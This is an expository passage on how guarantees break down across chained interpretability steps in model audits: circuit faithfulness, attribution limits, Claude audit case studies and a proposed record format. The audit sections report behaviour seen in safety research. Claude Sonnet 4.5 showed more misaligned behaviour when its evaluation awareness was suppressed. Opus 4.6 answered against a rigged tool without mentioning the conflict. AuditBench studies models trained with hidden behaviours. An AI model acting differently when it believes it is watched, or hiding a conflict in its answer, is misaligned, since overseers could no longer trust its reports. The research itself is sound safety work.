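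The third practice, searching for failures, distorts a plain average. Suppose a rare type of intervention makes up 10 percent of the target and fails half the time, while the rest fail 1 percent of the time. The true failure rate is 5.9 percent, but an auditor who samples both types equally would measure a rate of 25.5 percent. Asiaee multiplies each score by the intervention's probability under the target divided by its probability in the search. The weights are 0.2 for the rare type and 1.8 for the rest, which brings the average back to 5.9 percent. The search always draws a fixed share of its samples from the target to keep any weight from becoming very large.

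Reweighting kept the estimates correct in Asiaee's tests but did not reduce the number of runs needed. The better of two adaptive searches needed a median of 118 runs to show that one simplified network fell below 70 percent fidelity, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling. Adaptive searches also needed more runs than ordinary sampling to certify a good simplification.

The declared target also matters. Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits by removing half of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped the values of some remaining units between two images and compared the answers of the original and simplified networks. When each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the network simplified by the best method agreed with the original 99 percent of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify at least 90 percent agreement. At a 50 percent chance, agreement fell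 to 69 percent. An auditor who reported "99 percent fidelity" without the swap rate would leave out a condition on which that figure depends.

A number can be certified and still be irrelevant to the auditor's claim. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, restoring three name-mover heads on corrupted prompts recovered 96.4 percent of the normal behaviour, and 840 runs certified that the recovery was at least 95 percent. But when Gong and colleagues ablated the three heads on normal prompts, the logit difference fell by only about a tenth. Both results can be right, because the first measures the effect of restoring the heads and the second measures the effect of removing them. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but does not establish that the quantity captures the mechanism.

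Confidence also falls as a chain gets longer. If five steps each have a 95 percent guarantee, the chance that all five hold may be as low as 75 percent. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) lists how uncertainty spreads through multistage analyses among the field's research priorities, and notes that existing methods only partly cover cases where analysts revise the question, the data and the procedure as they go.

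### Averages that hide the model's errors

Even a precise average can leave out the cases an auditor cares about most. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 Mary-and-John prompts. The team compared the model with Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit and with circuits from three automatic methods. Under mean ablation, the circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong.

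The 26-head circuit kept about 96 percent of the average logit difference but reproduced 15 percent of the model's errors. Based on the published figures, it agreed with the model on about 98.8 percent of all prompts, which is less than the 99.1 percent that a list of the correct answers would have achieved.

The rarity of errors does not fully explain the gap. Gemma-2 wrongly answered 38 percent of the science questions that the team used to find one of its circuits. With 1 percent of the model's connections, that circuit reproduced 80.3 percent of the model's correct choices but only 54.4 percent of its wrong ones. Close decisions explain some of the gap, because models make many of their errors on them and a small disturbance can reverse them. When the team compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, the gap disappeared for one Llama circuit but remained for every circuit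 on the Mary-and-John task.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues added 63 pairs of a head and a token position to the 26-head circuit to find what it was missing. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of errors, up from 14.2 percent, while its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3 percent of errors.

Some of the added heads read the object that changes hands in the sentence. When the team replaced the information from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack", the extended circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object had therefore helped determine which name the model produced. An auditor who diagnosed these errors with the original circuit would have missed that influence.

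The team recommends reporting the circuit's agreement with the model separately for the model's right and wrong answers. They treat reproducing the model's errors as a necessary but not sufficient test, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

### Different circuits for the same mechanism

An auditor may also find different circuits for different inputs and conclude that the model uses different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this inference on a task in which a model repeats part of an earlier sequence. The researchers ran three searches for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of tokens, which produced 75 circuits. They chose four of the sets by how often the tokens occur in the training data.

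The circuits for rare tokens differed from those for common tokens and were larger. But connections found in only one frequency range's circuits also helped on the other ranges. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most ranges were enough to keep at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits. The search seems to return one of several circuits that work, so a difference between two circuits is weak evidence of a difference in mechanism.

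As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules. Direct ablations confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. The same tests detected the difference in these six models. The main study did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so the Pythia models could still treat rare tokens differently at that level.

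The paper also reports that a common way of testing circuits can raise their apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The search selects particular connections, but the test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If an auditor publishes the short list of selected connections with that accuracy, the accuracy was measured on a much larger circuit than the one listed.

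### A guarantee that does not support the conclusion

Every step in a chain can preserve a guarantee while the final conclusion depends on a different one. Attribution completeness is the clearest example. An analyst can pass scores back through several models, add them within groups and average them over inputs, and still have the correct total. The analyst may then advise someone to raise a feature because its score is positive, but completeness does not justify that advice.

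Bilodeau and colleagues make this precise. Their analyst uses a feature's score to choose between two descriptions of the model near an input, such as "raising income raises the output" and "raising income lowers it". Specificity is the lowest probability of choosing the first description for any model that fits it. Sensitivity is the corresponding figure for the second. For every complete and linear method,

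$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

An analyst who ignores the score and flips a coin has a specificity and sensitivity of ½, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the input, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the analyst asks about. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine either local behaviour with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this condition.

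Three one-feature models, not from the paper, illustrate the proof. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the only complete score is the output at 2 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of a small increase from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

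Each model follows straight lines between these points and continues its last line beyond 2. A and B have the same score but respond in opposite directions. A and C behave identically near the input but have different scores. The score depends on the model's behavior at the distant baseline, which the analyst isn't asking about.

The theorem describes the worst case over a class of models, so it does not show that every such score is useless. It does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. For a small enough change, the gradient also reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. But the experiments suggest that the problem is common in practice. In neural networks trained on tables and images, Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing at predicting the direction of a change or whether a feature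 mattered. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tables, but no method did well on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. The theorem shows that, for a rich class of models, the scores alone could not establish that conclusion, though it does not prove the conclusion false. They instead propose running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Evaluating the three models above at 1.9 and 2.1, for example, would distinguish A from B.

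### Audits of Claude models

Anthropic has published audits of its Claude models that chain interpretability operations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how Anthropic compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training, suppressed its representations of being evaluated, and trained probes to detect those representations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes parts of the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The method trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, and the trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

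In one case, the prompt asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The auditors then built an attribution graph, which showed that the precomputed answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did. In another case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of that language. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

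These descriptions also contain false statements, such as references to text that was not in the prompt. Reconstruction of the activations became more accurate during training, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same. A good reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee that any particular sentence is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes that recur across several tokens and confirm important findings by steering the model, inspecting training data or using other interpretability methods.

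Neither publication describes an auditor misled by a chain of valid steps, and no other audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to document such a case. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because auditors of real models seldom have a known answer to check their conclusions against and could easily miss such a mistake.

### Is a behavioural test enough?

One reply is that auditors should judge a chain by its final prediction of what the model will do. If that prediction is correct, the guarantees of the separate steps may not matter.

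*AuditBench* (2026) offers some support for this view. It consists of 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours, and an AI agent that tries to uncover those behaviours with different tools. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent, so testing them separately would have overstated their value in an audit. The agent did best with tools that study only the model's responses to prompts, although tools that examine its internals sometimes helped.

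The evidence is mixed. In another test with a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents given the team's activation descriptions traced the cause of the misalignment more often than agents without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results from implanted behaviours can depend on the training method and may not transfer to behaviours that arise naturally.

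Behavioural tests are also limited, because detecting rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If a model passes 1,000 random tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. With a million requests a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of practical approaches to interpretability, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one evaluation. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to 8 percent. The original test had therefore missed something, but the 8 percent figure also depends on a chain of steps. It was measured on a model with altered activations, and the alteration may have affected more than evaluation awareness. To apply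 the figure to the unaltered model in normal use, an auditor would need the kind of stepwise guarantee that the behavioural test was supposed to replace.

Finally, a correct prediction does not establish its cause. Models A and C in the earlier example behave identically near the input but differ elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that even a test of usefulness needs a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with a meaningless explanation. A behavioural test is strong evidence about inputs like those tested, but claims about causes or very different inputs need more support.

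### A record for each result

Auditors could keep the conditions attached to each result by giving it a record and updating that record at each step, much as Simon and colleagues attach labels to database tables. The design below is new and untested, and it combines ideas from the work above. The last column shows the record for the toxicity audit.

| Field | What it holds | Toxicity audit |
|---|---|---|
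| Model and output | The exact system that the result describes | First 12 layers plus a probe; the probe's score |
| Inputs | Their source, any filtering, and earlier uses | 500 toxic comments that the chatbot recognised; already used to choose heads |
| Reference | The baseline or replacement value | Averages over neutral comments |
| Intervention | What changed, and whether separately or together | Ten heads together |
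| Search | The number of candidates and the selection rule | Top 10 of 144 heads |
| Guarantee | The property, its evidence and its uncertainty | Measured mean drop of 70 percent; no valid interval |
| Breakdown | Results for important groups | Direct insults 85 percent, coded insults 10 percent, missed comments untested |

As in a database, rules would determine how each operation changes the record:

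- Selecting components marks the inputs as used. A later result on the same inputs counts as exploratory unless the auditor corrects for the selection.
- Ablating or steering a component changes the model field. A result about the altered model does not automatically apply to the original.
- Averaging keeps the sums, the counts and the breakdown. If a group has no data, the average supports no claim about that group.
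- Combining two results requires matching models, outputs, inputs and references, or a stated reason why a difference does no harm.
- An operation without a proven rule passes on no guarantee, so the auditor has to measure the property again.

Software that applied these rules would reject the claim that ten heads perform 70 percent of the chatbot's toxicity detection. It would allow the longer statement that, in an exploratory test on 500 toxic comments the chatbot had recognised, replacing ten heads' outputs with neutral averages lowered a probe's score by 70 percent on average, but by only 10 percent for coded insults. A reader could then see that this result does not answer the company's question about failures.

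CircuitKIT, the software library by Seth and colleagues, already includes part of such a record. Its discovery methods all produce a file called CircuitScores, which stores the task, the model, the search method and its settings, the level of detail and a score for each component. Other parts of the library can read this file whichever method produced it, so the shared format helps make the operations closed in the sense used here.

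The library also checks some conditions. Before a search, it can grade a dataset on eight points, including whether the model answers the prompts correctly often enough. After the search, it can test a circuit in six ways, such as repeating the search on new samples, comparing the circuit with random ones, and applying it to a related task. It marks a faithfulness ratio as invalid if the denominator is close to zero.

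However, these test results go into a separate FaithfulnessReport. The functions that prune or edit a model take CircuitScores as their input, so a user can prune or edit based on a circuit without testing it first. The published description of CircuitScores lists no field that records which later operations the scores can support. Adding the test results and a list of permitted uses to the CircuitScores file would bring it closer to the database approach.

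Like database labels, a record of this kind would be only as reliable as the information people enter. An auditor could forget to mention an abandoned search or choose groups that hide a failure. The last rule would also block some correct conclusions, since few interpretability operations have proven rules for what happens to a guarantee at the next step.
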